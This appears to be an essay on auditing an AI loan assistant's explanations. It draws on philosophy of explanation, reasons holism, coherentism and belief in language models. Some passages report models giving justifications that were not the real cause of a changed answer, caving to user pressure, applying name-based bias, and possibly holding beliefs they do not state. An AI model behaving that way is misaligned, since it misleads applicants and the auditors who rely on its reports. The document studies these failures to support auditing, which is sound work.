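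"Something new" has to include arguments as well as facts. If the assistant divided wrongly and Dana points this out, her reply adds no facts to her file, and the assistant was already committed to the right percentage. But her reply does give the assistant a reason that the first explanation overlooked. The same applies if she only asks "Are you sure?" and the assistant rechecks its work and finds the error itself. The new letter should then give the error as the reason for the change, since Dana's doubt would not have changed a correct calculation.

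An assistant could appear to satisfy the rule by citing whatever evidence is available. Guo and Cui warn that a model can cite evidence to justify a changed answer even when something else helped to cause the change. The auditor can check by adding the bureau's letter to Monday's file and rerunning the application from the start, leaving out any objection from Dana. If the assistant still refuses the loan, the letter probably did not cause the earlier change.

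Guo and Cui use a fuller version of this check, with four runs: one with neither evidence nor pressure, one with evidence alone, one with pressure alone, and one with both. In the runs without pressure, the same person sends a neutral message. When that message encouraged the model to consider the evidence, the measured effect of pressure shrank. Across 36 scenarios, evidence changed Qwen3 8B's stated judgment more than pressure did, but pressure changed its recommended action more than evidence did. The auditor should therefore compare the decisions in the four runs as well as the reasons.

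The rule also applies when the assistant refuses to change its answer. If Dana sends the bureau's letter and the assistant only repeats that her debt is high, it has ignored information that would have changed its first assessment. Contrary to AGM's success postulate, the assistant could still reject the letter because the bureau has no record of sending it, but it has to state that reason.

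## When the context accounts for the difference

Explanations can also differ when nobody has supplied new evidence or applied any pressure. Suppose Dana receives two letters about a bank's refusal of her application. One gives her high debt as the reason, and the other gives her complete file. The second reason sounds absurd without the question it answers. Dana had asked why the bank turned her down at once but put her neighbour's application on hold, and the bank puts an application on hold only if a document is missing.

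### What a why-question leaves unsaid

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated the point with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The story shows how a true answer can miss the question. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, corner stores. The exchange is apocryphal, as the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* notes.

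The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation around such cases in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In this theory an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact to be explained.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives to that fact.
- The relevance relation determines what kind of factor counts as an answer.

The words of a question usually give only the topic, and the context supplies the rest.

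A contrast class is not enough without a relevance relation. Van Fraassen credits the idea of contrasts to Bengt Hansson, who proposed that an answer is good if it makes the topic more probable than the average member of the contrast class. By that test, "you applied online" explains why the bank refused Dana if it refuses 80 percent of online applicants, because the average probability of refusal and approval is 50 percent. But the bank might also refuse 80 percent of other applicants, in which case applying online made no difference.

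Relevance can also vary while the contrast stays the same. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on probably wants to hear that they are expecting company. If the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, he wants to hear that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb through it. Likewise, an engineer who asks why the bank's software refused Dana may want to know that her risk score was 580 and the cut-off was 600, but Dana would learn little from that answer.

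Some contrastive questions have no answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only a few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers don't, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club has had untreated syphilis, nobody can explain why he has paresis and the other members don't. In the same way, high debt explains why the bank refused Dana rather than Priya, but not why it refused Dana rather than Omar, whose file shows the same four features. An assistant that can't answer the question about Omar should say so, not repeat its answer about Priya.

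### Refused rather than approved, or rather than deferred

On van Fraassen's account, a person who answers "because A" claims that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the way the question requires. Dana's two letters make these claims:

| | Refused rather than approved | Refused rather than deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The bank refused the loan | The bank refused the loan |
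| Alternative | It did not approve the loan | It did not defer the decision |
| Fact cited | Repayments take 45 percent of Dana's income, and the limit is 40 percent | No document was missing |
| Relevance | With repayments under the limit, the bank would have approved | With a document missing, the bank would have waited |

All of these claims can be true together, so the letters are consistent. The contrast affects only which fact is worth citing. If the letter about deferral had added that Dana's repayments took only 30 percent of her income, it would contradict the other letter, whatever she had asked.

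Van Fraassen takes another example from Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician might give the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen holds that in a sense these answers cannot be combined, because each expert holds fixed what another varies. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and imagines lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. An accident report can still include both answers without contradiction, as long as it makes clear what each expert holds fixed.

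Advice about what would have happened works the same way. One letter might tell Luis that he would have got the loan if he had paid off his car first, and another might tell him that the bank would still have refused him. The first assumes that he would have kept his savings, and the second that he would have spent them on the car. Van Fraassen uses context dependence to solve Lewis Carroll's barbershop puzzle. Allen has been ill, so if he goes out, Brown must go with him. But when the third barber is away, somebody has to mind the shop, so if Allen goes out, Brown must stay in. Each statement about Brown is true when we hold fixed the reason given for it and ignore the other reason.

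If van Fraassen is right, a bank cannot avoid these complications by giving everyone one complete explanation, because no such explanation exists. Even an omniscient being, he argues, would have the information to answer any question but no explanation until someone's interests raised a question. But a bank can store each question with its answer, so that an auditor can tell which contrast each letter addressed.

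Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory does not adequately limit relevance relations. If any relation can count as relevant, almost any truth can explain almost any other. This matters for loan letters because an assistant that gave two conflicting reasons could always claim that they answered different questions.

### What differs, and what only sounds different

The contrast is one of several things that can make explanations differ. The table lists five and shows whether each one changes the commitments or only how they are expressed.

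| Source of the difference | Example | Do the commitments differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast asked about | "Your debt is high" and "your file was complete" | Yes, but they are compatible |
| Standard in force | Debt at 45 percent of income is "high" for a personal loan and "not high" for a car loan | Yes, because each letter relies on a different rule |
| Vague or relative word | A $10,000 loan is "large" in one letter and "modest" in another | No, unless a decision depends on the word |
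| Listener's knowledge | Dana's letter states the limit, and the note to a loan officer leaves it out | No |
| Level of detail | "Your debt is high" and "your repayments take 45 percent of your income, above our limit of 40 percent" | No, if the longer version implies the shorter one |

A difference over the word "high" can be a difference in wording or in standards, and the two are easy to confuse. An auditor can tell them apart by replacing the word with the figure. If the letters then agree about everything, including what follows for the applicant, only the wording differed. If 45 percent still leads to a refusal in one letter and an approval in the other, the standards differed, and the auditor should ask where they came from.

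Vague words give an assistant too much latitude. There is no exact point at which a credit history stops being short, so calling a 20-month history "short" in one letter and "reasonable" in another is harmless in itself. But if the assistant refuses one applicant because 20 months is short and approves another because 20 months is reasonable, it has applied different standards to them, and the vagueness of the word doesn't excuse that.

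An explanation can also be too short. Suppose the assistant refused Dana because she had both high debt and a short history, and would have approved her with only one of these weaknesses. A letter that mentions only the debt contains nothing false about her file, but she will probably take it to mean that her debt alone was enough for a refusal. It is also unsafe to leave out a fact merely because the listener knows it, because Dana may know that her history is short without knowing that it mattered.

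### Reasons that change direction

In all of these examples, high debt has counted against the applicant whenever it has counted at all. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that no reason is guaranteed to be this consistent. On this view, called holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or may count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny can be a reason to make it or a reason to keep quiet. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, uses the example of lying, which is normally something to avoid but may be appropriate in a bluffing game.

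Holists have names for the circumstances that make the difference. A *defeater* cancels a reason. If a joke would be offensive, for example, its being funny is no longer a reason to tell it. (Canavotto's defeaters, in the logic of precedent, were earlier cases.) An *enabler* allows a feature to be a reason without being part of that reason, as an appreciative audience does for the joke's being funny. An *intensifier* strengthens a reason, and an *attenuator* weakens it. If Dana's employer had agreed to make her repayments, that would defeat her high debt as a reason to refuse the loan. If her job were about to end, that would intensify her debt as a reason to refuse.

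A factor's effect can also reverse completely in lending. Suppose Dana applies for a single, cheaper loan to replace her existing debts, which would cut her repayments from $1,800 a month to $1,300. Her high repayments, which counted against an ordinary personal loan, now count in favour of this one because it would reduce them.

The reason model of precedent cannot represent such a reversal, because it assigns each factor to one side before comparing any cases. An auditor who applied it mechanically would fault the assistant for approving the new loan "because your repayments are high". The strict reading of reasons can represent the reversal, because it doesn't assign factors to sides in advance and a sufficient reason can include the type of loan.

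If holism is right, comparing letters only within one type of loan may not be enough, because other circumstances, such as the loan's purpose or the applicant's age, could also reverse a reason. An auditor who grouped letters by every circumstance that might matter would soon have only one letter in each group, with no others to check it against for consistency.

#### How much of this the critics accept

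Dancy takes holism to support particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. If the same were true of lending, an auditor could never hold the assistant to a general rule. Critics have attacked both holism and the inference from holism to particularism.

One reply is that the reasons in these examples are incomplete. "High repayments" was only part of the reason against Dana's first loan. The full reason was "high repayments that this loan would add to", which always counts against a loan. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz, among other philosophers, have proposed such "whole" reasons. But according to the encyclopedia, if reasons become large bundles of facts, the same reason may seldom occur twice. Loan letters that cite an applicant's whole file have the same drawback.

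A more promising reply accepts holism but denies that it rules out principles. Pekka Väyrynen argues, as do Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, that reasons, enablers and defeaters might follow a pattern that someone could write down. McKeever and Ridge suggest that Kant thought of happiness this way. On this view, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such pattern would be a "cosmic accident". Even if he is right about ethics, his answer doesn't apply to a bank that creates a pattern on purpose by writing a lending policy. We would have to test whether a language model's own judgments follow a pattern.

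Particularists also hold that no finite rule determines how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Selim Berker argues that they therefore have no coherent notion of a reason, because it is hard to see what "counts in favour" means if nobody can state how counting in favour affects the outcome. An assistant would have the same problem if it claimed that Dana's debt "counted against" her but accepted no general consequences for any decision.

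Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a middle position called "weak particularism", on which some considerations can count for a decision in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This seems the most natural view of lending. High repayments could count in the applicant's favour in some applications, but it is hard to think of one in which a forged payslip would.

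Even if most features can count in favour of something in one context and against it in another, they differ in how they normally count. High debt normally counts against a loan, whereas shoe size normally makes no difference. Some particularists explain this with default reasons, features that have a certain force unless something interferes. On one version, we need to explain why pain is not bad when it isn't, but not why it is bad when it is. McKeever and Ridge argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to help particularists. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, adds that appeals to default reasons cannot uniquely support particularism. The asymmetry is useful for loan letters whichever side is right. The assistant must explain why high debt counts in an applicant's favour when it does, but need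 not explain why it counts against her in the normal case.

#### Rules that switch other rules off

Horty, whose *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) concerns how earlier decisions constrain later courts, had already developed a more flexible account in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). It uses default logic, in which a rule applies unless something overrides it or takes it out of play. Three rules of this kind are enough for Dana's two applications:

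1. If repayments are high, refuse.
2. If the loan would replace the existing debts, ignore rule 1.
3. If repayments are high and the loan would replace the existing debts, approve.

For the ordinary loan, only rule 1 applies. For the replacement loan, rule 2 switches off rule 1, and rule 3 favours approval. Horty calls what rule 2 does undercutting defeat. It differs from outweighing because it removes a reason from consideration instead of supplying a stronger one. The rules are the same for both loans, although high repayments count against the first and for the second.

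Dancy could object that rule 3 treats the purpose of the loan as part of the reason, when it is really an enabler. An auditor can leave that dispute open, because both descriptions predict the same decisions. The reversal must have a stated cause, and that cause must have the same effect on the next applicant. Horty's framework also lets the priorities between rules depend on further default rules. A bank could therefore adopt a general policy that rules for a particular type of loan normally take priority over rules for all loans, and still allow exceptions.

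### A criterion for innocent difference

Context can excuse a mismatch between explanations, but an assistant could also use it to excuse almost anything. A difference is innocent if some contextual factor accounts for it and meets four conditions:

1. Someone can state the factor.
2. The system accepts both explanations once it has the statement in front of it.
3. The system applies the factor in other cases.
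4. Nobody invented the factor to remove the conflict.

Someone must be able to state the factor, so a reply such as "every application is different" is not enough. The auditor should be able to write both explanations and the factor in one paragraph and find no contradiction.

Getting a language model to accept both explanations proves little by itself, because models often agree with whatever a user suggests. The auditor therefore needs a control, and can get one by offering, in some conversations, a factor that has nothing to do with the difference, such as the day of the week on which the assistant wrote each letter. If the assistant accepts that as readily as the real factor, its agreement is not evidence that the real factor explains the difference.

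The third condition rules out standards that a model uses only when they are convenient. Gemini 2.5 Flash's standard for "south of" in the Ajay River questions fails this condition, because the model dropped it when the question named the two places in the other order.

The fourth condition is the hardest to get right. It is meant to catch an assistant that rereads an earlier letter more narrowly each time the letter becomes inconvenient. But a careful judge may discover the factor that distinguished two cases only when somebody compares them, so requiring the factor to have been on record before the conflict came to light would be too strict. It should be enough that the factor was already affecting decisions. The auditor can check this by changing only that factor in old applications and running them in fresh conversations in which the assistant hasn't seen the challenge. If the decisions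 stay the same, the assistant probably made the factor up.

#### An explanation for two audiences

Suppose the assistant writes to Dana, "Your monthly repayments are too large for your income." In a note to a loan officer about the same refusal, it writes, "Debt-to-income ratio 45 percent, cap 40 percent; 14 months of history was a minor factor." The explanations differ because the readers have different expertise. This difference is innocent because the assistant can accept both versions, it writes to other customers and officers in the same two styles, and the bank had instructed it to do so before Dana applied.

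The difference would not be innocent if the note to the officer gave Dana's short history as the main reason. A reader's expertise can explain why one version contains a technical term or leaves out a minor factor, but it can't change which factor decided the case. Even after the auditor states the factor, the two letters conflict. A version that blamed a shortage of funds to spare Dana's feelings would not be innocent either, because it would be false.

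#### A standard that changed by policy

In February the bank refuses Dana a loan because her debt, at 45 percent of her income, is high. On March 1 it raises its debt limit for personal loans from 40 to 50 percent of income. Later that month it approves Marta, whose debt is also 45 percent of her income, and describes this level as moderate in its letter to her.

Dana's circumstances didn't change, and the bank learned nothing new about her, so February's letter needs no correction. Both letters can stand once the policy's date is added. To test the third condition, the auditor can look at other applicants on either side of March 1. If the assistant refused somebody in March because repayments of 46 percent were high, the new limit doesn't explain its decisions. A policy document dated no later than Marta's approval satisfies the fourth condition.

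The policy must still state precisely whom it covers. Someone who applied in February and received a decision in March might fall under either limit. If the assistant uses the old limit for some of these applicants and the new one for others, the change of policy does not justify the difference. A different limit would not justify it either if the bank had merely replaced its assistant with a newer model that happened to be more lenient, because the bank's standard would not have changed.

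#### A decision that varies with the applicant's name

An experimenter can test whether a name affects a decision by holding everything else fixed. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model review small-business loan applications. Only the name changes, while the instructions and the evidence about income, late payments and savings stay the same. A name doesn't alter the question, the lending standard or the applicant's ability to repay, so at first sight it justifies a different decision no more than a missing comma would.

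*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that rejected a loan application from a janitor with an annual income of $156,564, reasoning that the income was exceptionally high for the job and might indicate fraud. In a version that described the applicant as African American, the model called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

Holism allows a high income to count for an applicant, because it helps with repayment, or against one, because it is odd for a janitor. But the job and the income were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the reversal. If ethnicity explains it, the factor would be something like "a high income is suspicious unless the applicant is African American". A model that rejected this sentence would fail the second condition, and accepting it would show that the model discriminates. If the reversal was only chance, no factor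 accounts for it, and the reversal fails the first condition. Repeated runs would show whether the cause was ethnicity or chance.

The stated reasons often won't reveal the problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* also reports that adding Spanish to a résumé made QwQ-32B about 4 percentage points more favourable to candidates for an IT job that didn't require it, though the model mentioned the language in only 11.8 percent of cases. An auditor who only compares letters would miss most of these cases, so the auditor has to change the input.

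Other audits found little or no effect of names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) paired loan applications with the same credit risk but typically White or typically Black names, and found no statistically significant difference in approval rates. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audited hiring in November 2026 and found no overall evidence that scores varied with names, though examples suggested they might for particular combinations of model and job. A bank should therefore test its own assistant on its own loans rather than rely on an average.

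A test also needs borderline applications, since a name is unlikely to change the decision on a hopeless one. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), one open-weight model returned a positive decision for 92.7 percent of the clearly strong loan applications, 56.0 percent of the borderline ones and 11.7 percent of the clearly weak ones, which left plenty of room for names to affect the decisions. The benchmark found no effect in lending, which is evidence against a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations but provides little evidence about one of 0.5.

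The criterion cannot catch every unfair use of a name. *MortarBench* (2026) inserted deposits into a mortgage applicant's bank statement and asked models which deposits could be of foreign origin. For a mix of personal and company names, the models on average classified deposits with non-English names as foreign 58.3 percentage points more often than deposits with English names. In a separate test with fictitious company names translated into other languages, the average gap was 64.9 points. A model could state this factor openly ("I flagged the deposit because the name is not English"), accept both classifications, apply the factor to every statement, and have done so all along. Its explanations would then meet all four conditions for consistency, but applicants with foreign-sounding names would still face more questions about their money. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or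 national origin, even if they do so consistently.

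## Whether coherent explanations are evidence of belief

Suppose an auditor reads everything the assistant has written about Dana and finds that the figures match, the reasons support the refusal, and every change follows a document that justifies it. The auditor might conclude that the letters are true, or that the assistant believes what it wrote. Neither conclusion implies the other. A careful liar can tell a coherent story without believing it, and a loan officer with an inaccurate file can believe a coherent story that is false. Philosophers have studied whether coherence is evidence of truth for much longer than whether it is evidence of belief, and their results about truth also help with the question about belief.

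### From coherence to truth

People usually support a belief with other beliefs, which need support too, so the demand for reasons seems endless. Coherentists reply that beliefs are justified together rather than one at a time. In Laurence BonJour's 1985 version, coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and each belief is justified by contributing to the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists BonJour's standards for coherence. The beliefs must be consistent, and they should support one another through many strong inferences, leave few anomalies unexplained, and not split into groups with little connection between them.

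A good detective novel can meet all these standards. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it seems to provide no evidence about the world outside them. Two novels can also be equally coherent and contradict each other. As Roche recounts in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, BonJour answered that if a system gives weight to observations and stays coherent and stable over a long period, its beliefs are probably true, and the longer this lasts, the more probable they are. By that standard, a thousand loan letters that agree only with one another are weak evidence. They become much better evidence if they still fit together after the bank has added new payslips, a bureau correction and a year of repayments.

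### When witnesses agree

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent memories to witnesses. Suppose several people, each fairly unreliable, tell the same story without having spoken to one another. They could have told many different false stories, so they would be unlikely to tell the same one unless it were true.

The argument is easy to check with numbers. Suppose the bank gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that Dana took out the disputed car loan. Two independent witnesses, each right 70 percent of the time, both say that she did. If she did, the chance of hearing this from both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If she did not, it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The probability that she took out the loan is now

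0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

Changing the witnesses changes the result, even though they still agree:

| The two witnesses | Probability that Dana took out the loan |
|---|---|
| Each right 70 percent of the time, independent | 0.84 |
| The same, but the second copies the first half the time | 0.75 |
| The same, but the second always copies the first | 0.70 |
| Each right 50 percent of the time, independent | 0.50 |

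The reports are equally coherent in every row.

Two letters from the assistant are rarely independent evidence. If the first letter is in the prompt when the assistant writes the second, the assistant may copy from it. Writing the letters in separate conversations prevents this, but both still rely on the same file and the same trained model, so a mix-up at the credit bureau would affect both letters. Agreement among twenty such letters is good evidence that a figure is not a random slip, but hardly any evidence that the file is right.

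### Witnesses with no credibility

Lewis thought that witnesses' agreement could support a story only if each witness had at least a little credibility. BonJour held that enough agreement could establish the story even if the witnesses had none, or were habitual liars.

A witness is usually defined as having no credibility if their report doesn't change the probability of the claim. Michael Huemer, and later Erik Olsson in a more general form, proved that on this definition, agreement among independent witnesses with no credibility doesn't make the claim more probable. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even twenty of them change nothing. An objection from an applicant who would protest against any refusal has the same ratio, because it is equally likely whether or not the refusal was right.

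Roche defends coherentism by reading BonJour differently. On this reading, a report has no credibility if its claim has a probability of 0.5 once we have heard it. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness is equally likely to always tell the truth or to always lie by accusing a random innocent suspect. When one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 0.1 to 0.5. When a second independently names Smith, it rises to 0.9, because two liars with nine innocent people to choose from would seldom choose the same one. BonJour would be right even about habitual liars, since if each witness had an 80 percent chance of being a liar, four who independently named Smith would raise the probability to about 0.74.

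The first witness in this example had plenty of credibility on the usual definition, because their testimony raised the probability of Smith's guilt fivefold. So Lewis and BonJour may both have been right about different things.

Roche also argues that coherentists can accept Lewis's requirement. They hold that a belief is justified only if other beliefs support it, but they can still accept that an unsupported belief can be a good sign of the truth. In an example adapted from BonJour, Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance that he knows nothing about, and it makes him believe that the President is in New York. His belief makes it much more likely that the President is there, although he has no reason to hold it. An assistant that reliably recalled the right interest rate but could not support it would be in the same position.

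This seems a good defence of coherentism, but an auditor still needs some independent reason to trust the letters. The example with ten suspects does suggest looking for agreement on questions with many possible answers. There are only two answers to whether Dana's debt is high, so two careless letters could easily match by luck. They would be much less likely to match on a figure of $1,800.

### Does more coherence mean more truth?

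One might still hope that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more likely to be true. Two theorems show that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and one by Olsson (2005). Both make assumptions that should favour coherence:

- The reports are independent, in that each depends only on the fact it describes and not on the other reports.
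- Each report has some credibility of its own.
- The witnesses are equally reliable in the two sets.
- The degree of coherence depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and in combination, and not on who made them.

Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three claims where the first set is more likely to be true if the witnesses reporting the claims are less reliable, and the second is more likely to be true if they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is the less probable one at some level of reliability. Their proof also holds fixed how probable the claims were before anyone reported them.

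Olsson's proof lets that initial probability vary and needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. For example, suppose a reliable witness always names the culprit and an unreliable one picks a suspect at random. The table gives the probability that two agreeing witnesses are right.

| | Each witness has a 10 percent chance of being reliable | Each witness has a 50 percent chance of being reliable |
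|---|---|---|
| They name the same one of ten suspects | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| They name the same one of two suspects | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Tomoji Shogenji's popular measure divides the probability that both claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. It scores the first pair of reports at 10 and the second at 2, so it favours the less probable pair in the left-hand column. The opposite ranking would fail in the right-hand column. Another measure, based on how far the claims overlap, avoids the mistake because it gives every case of complete agreement a score of 1 and so treats the two pairs alike.

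Critics of the theorems mostly dispute the assumptions, such as what counts as holding other things equal. Others accept the theorems and look for a weaker connection between coherence and probability. In Angere's computer simulations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all the established measures gave the more probable set the higher coherence score in most cases. A coherence score for loan letters could therefore be a useful rule of thumb, but a bank should not rely on it without knowing how often the assistant is right.

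The easiest way to make an explanation more coherent is to add to it. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a similar case to argue that coherence does not lead to truth, since adding a third claim to two others can never make the whole set more probable. Bovens and Olsson replied that the third claim comes with a third report, and that the larger set can be more probable given all the reports. This reply requires a third witness. If a language model invents a detail to connect two awkward facts in Dana's file, the letter becomes more coherent without any new evidence to support it.

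Incoherence is easier to use than coherence, because it is often a good reason to look for a mistake. In *Latent Coherence*, the models' average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on questions where a model's probabilities fitted together badly as on questions where they fitted together well.

### From coherence to a believer

An auditor can use the same arithmetic to judge whether the assistant believes what it writes in its letters. The auditor would compare how likely coherent letters are if the assistant believes them with how likely they are if it doesn't.

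Suppose the auditor starts with a probability of 0.5 that the assistant has a belief about Dana's debt. If coherent letters have a probability of 0.9 given such a belief and 0.6 without one, finding them raises the 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If a harder test reduces the 0.6 to 0.1, passing it raises the 0.5 to 0.9. Nobody knows the true values for any model, but the comparison shows what a better test has to do. It has to be one that a system without beliefs would probably fail. At least four things could produce coherent letters without a belief about Dana:

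| Rival explanation | How it could make the letters agree | A test that makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training text | The model has read many letters that treat such debts as high | Give the bank an unusual rule that no ordinary letter follows |
| Earlier answers still in view | The model repeats what it finds in the conversation | Ask questions that the earlier letters do not answer |
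| A maintained persona | The model keeps up the part of a cautious loan officer | Change the role and ask for the same facts |
| Training for consistency | Developers rewarded answers that match | Use kinds of inference that the training did not cover |

Starting a new conversation prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, but if Beckmann and Butlin are right that beliefs belong to the model as it runs in one conversation, it also replaces the believer being tested. Coherence then becomes less likely under both hypotheses. If the two probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.1, passing the test raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.83 instead of 0.9. It may be better to stay in the same conversation and ask whether Dana would be under the limit if she earned $4,600 a month, which she would, at 39 percent. Copying the sentence "Your debt is high" does not help the model answer that question.

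The persona is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Lewis remarked that a novel's coherence gives us no reason at all to believe its events happened. It does give us reason to think somebody kept track of the plot. Similarly, coherent letters might show that the model keeps track of what its loan officer has claimed, without showing that anything in the model takes those claims to be true. One check is to have the assistant argue for Dana, since her figures should stay the same when its role changes.

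Training for consistency weakens coherent explanations as evidence of belief. If developers reward matching answers until a system without beliefs would produce coherent letters 85 percent of the time, finding such letters raises the probability of belief only from 0.5 to about 0.51. A bank that trains its assistant to stop contradicting itself may serve its customers better, but the assistant's consistency then loses most of its value as evidence of belief.

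### Four criteria for an internal belief

Since all four rivals can produce the right words, some philosophers look at what happens inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly here. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and might not want it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model's network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state a belief:

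- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state mostly matches the truth.
- *Coherence*: the state roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, covers combinations of claims, and stays the same when someone rewords a claim. (Mutual support is not required.)
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
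- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Each of these criteria is a matter of degree, and the more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to call that state a belief.

Coherence is not enough to establish belief, because states other than beliefs can also be coherent. A state that marked sentences as true or false in some imaginary world would obey logic perfectly. A state that marked what most Westerners believe, or what is both true and easy to look up, might come close. A method that searches for a coherent state may find any of these. Herrmann and Levinstein tested such a method in earlier work and found it fragile.

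Accuracy is also insufficient on its own, for a similar reason. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, using plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

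To test whether the assistant uses a state, researchers alter the state and see what changes. Suppose they found a state that seemed to mark Dana's debt as high, and switched it to "not high". If both the decision and the letter changed, the state would be a good candidate for a belief. If only the letter changed, the state would affect how the assistant explains the refusal but not the refusal itself. Researchers could not distinguish these two possibilities just by reading the letters, however coherent they were.

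Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any current model meets all four criteria, and they report some weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the activity pattern that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) also say that existing methods fall short of the standard. It is therefore unclear whether the models lack beliefs or the methods fail to find them.

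### Representing and acting

An internal state could represent the world and still not be a belief, if nothing in the system acts on it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat representation and action as separate questions, and reach a different answer to each.

They think the evidence for representation is strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers used probes to identify from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers edited that activity to change a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. But later work suggests that the model combines many local rules of thumb rather than forming a single consistent picture of the game.

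Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. It is natural to describe software agents that write code, run tests and try again after a failure in terms of beliefs and plans. But these agents get their goals from a user's prompt and usually begin each session with no memory of the last. The loan assistant acts by granting and refusing loans, but its range of actions is narrow.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because a small change in wording can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a session writing poetry and a session playing chess need not agree. Or the model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. The second possibility is a problem for an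 auditor, because a system that doesn't state its stable beliefs could produce coherent explanations as well as contradictory ones.

### Belief as a pattern

Many philosophers reject the assumption behind all of this, that a belief is something behind the letters which they may or may not reveal. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if its behaviour follows patterns that we can predict fairly simply by treating it as rational, but can't easily predict from its physics or design. He accepted that, on this view, a good enough chess computer would have beliefs. Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that a system must be fairly coherent to have any beliefs at all.

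In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. To believe this is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, recoil on seeing them, and think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. Anyone who has this pattern across a wide range of situations has the belief, whatever is going on inside them. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes them outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, not in having that kind of brain.

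On this view, coherence is part of what belief is. When the assistant refuses Dana because her debt is high, advises her to pay some of it off and sets her a low credit limit, these responses are parts of the belief rather than evidence for it. An auditor who has seen only some of them must still infer the rest of the pattern. That requires varied tests, because the responses might stop agreeing when the assistant can no longer see its earlier letters. But training for consistency is no longer a rival explanation to belief. Schwitzgebel holds that the history of the dispositions does not matter, so training that produced the whole pattern would also have produced the belief.

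A standard objection uses a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its letters to Dana could be perfectly coherent, yet most people would hesitate to say that it believed them. Language models are not literally lookup tables, since, as Millière and Buckner note, they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only so much. But the example still shows where views of belief differ. A strict behaviourist has to accept that the table has beliefs, while someone who thinks that belief requires the right internal representations will deny it, however well the table performs.

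Schwitzgebel's best argument for the pattern view is that we care what a friend believes because we want to know what she will do, feel and conclude. If aliens with very different brains behaved and felt just as we do, and a philosopher insisted that they only "schmelieve" things, we would soon want a word for what believing and schmelieving have in common, and that word would be more useful.

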